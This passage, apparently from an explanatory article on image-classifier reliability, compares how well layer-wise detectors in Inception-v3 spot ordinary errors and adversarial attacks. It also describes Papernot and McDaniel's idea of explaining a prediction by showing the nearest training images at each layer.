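The best layer for spotting errors also differs from the best layer for spotting attacks. In Inception-v3, the detector's accuracy on ordinary errors rose from 46% at the first layer tested to 79% at the last. But its accuracy on the twenty-step attack fell almost to chance at the last layer, where the attacked pictures resembled genuine members of the target class. An ordinary error probably lies nearer the edge of the class the network chose. The figures for ordinary errors are probably too high, because random noise added to many of those pictures produced mistakes that were easy to spot.

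Papernot and McDaniel suggest explaining an answer by showing the nearest training images at each layer. This may be more useful to people than a score. If a network labels a banana "ice cream" but the nearest images at its middle layers are mostly bananas, a person can see that the answer is doubtful and what the right one might be. The person can compare these images with the original photograph, and doesn't need a threshold or a rule for combining the layers.
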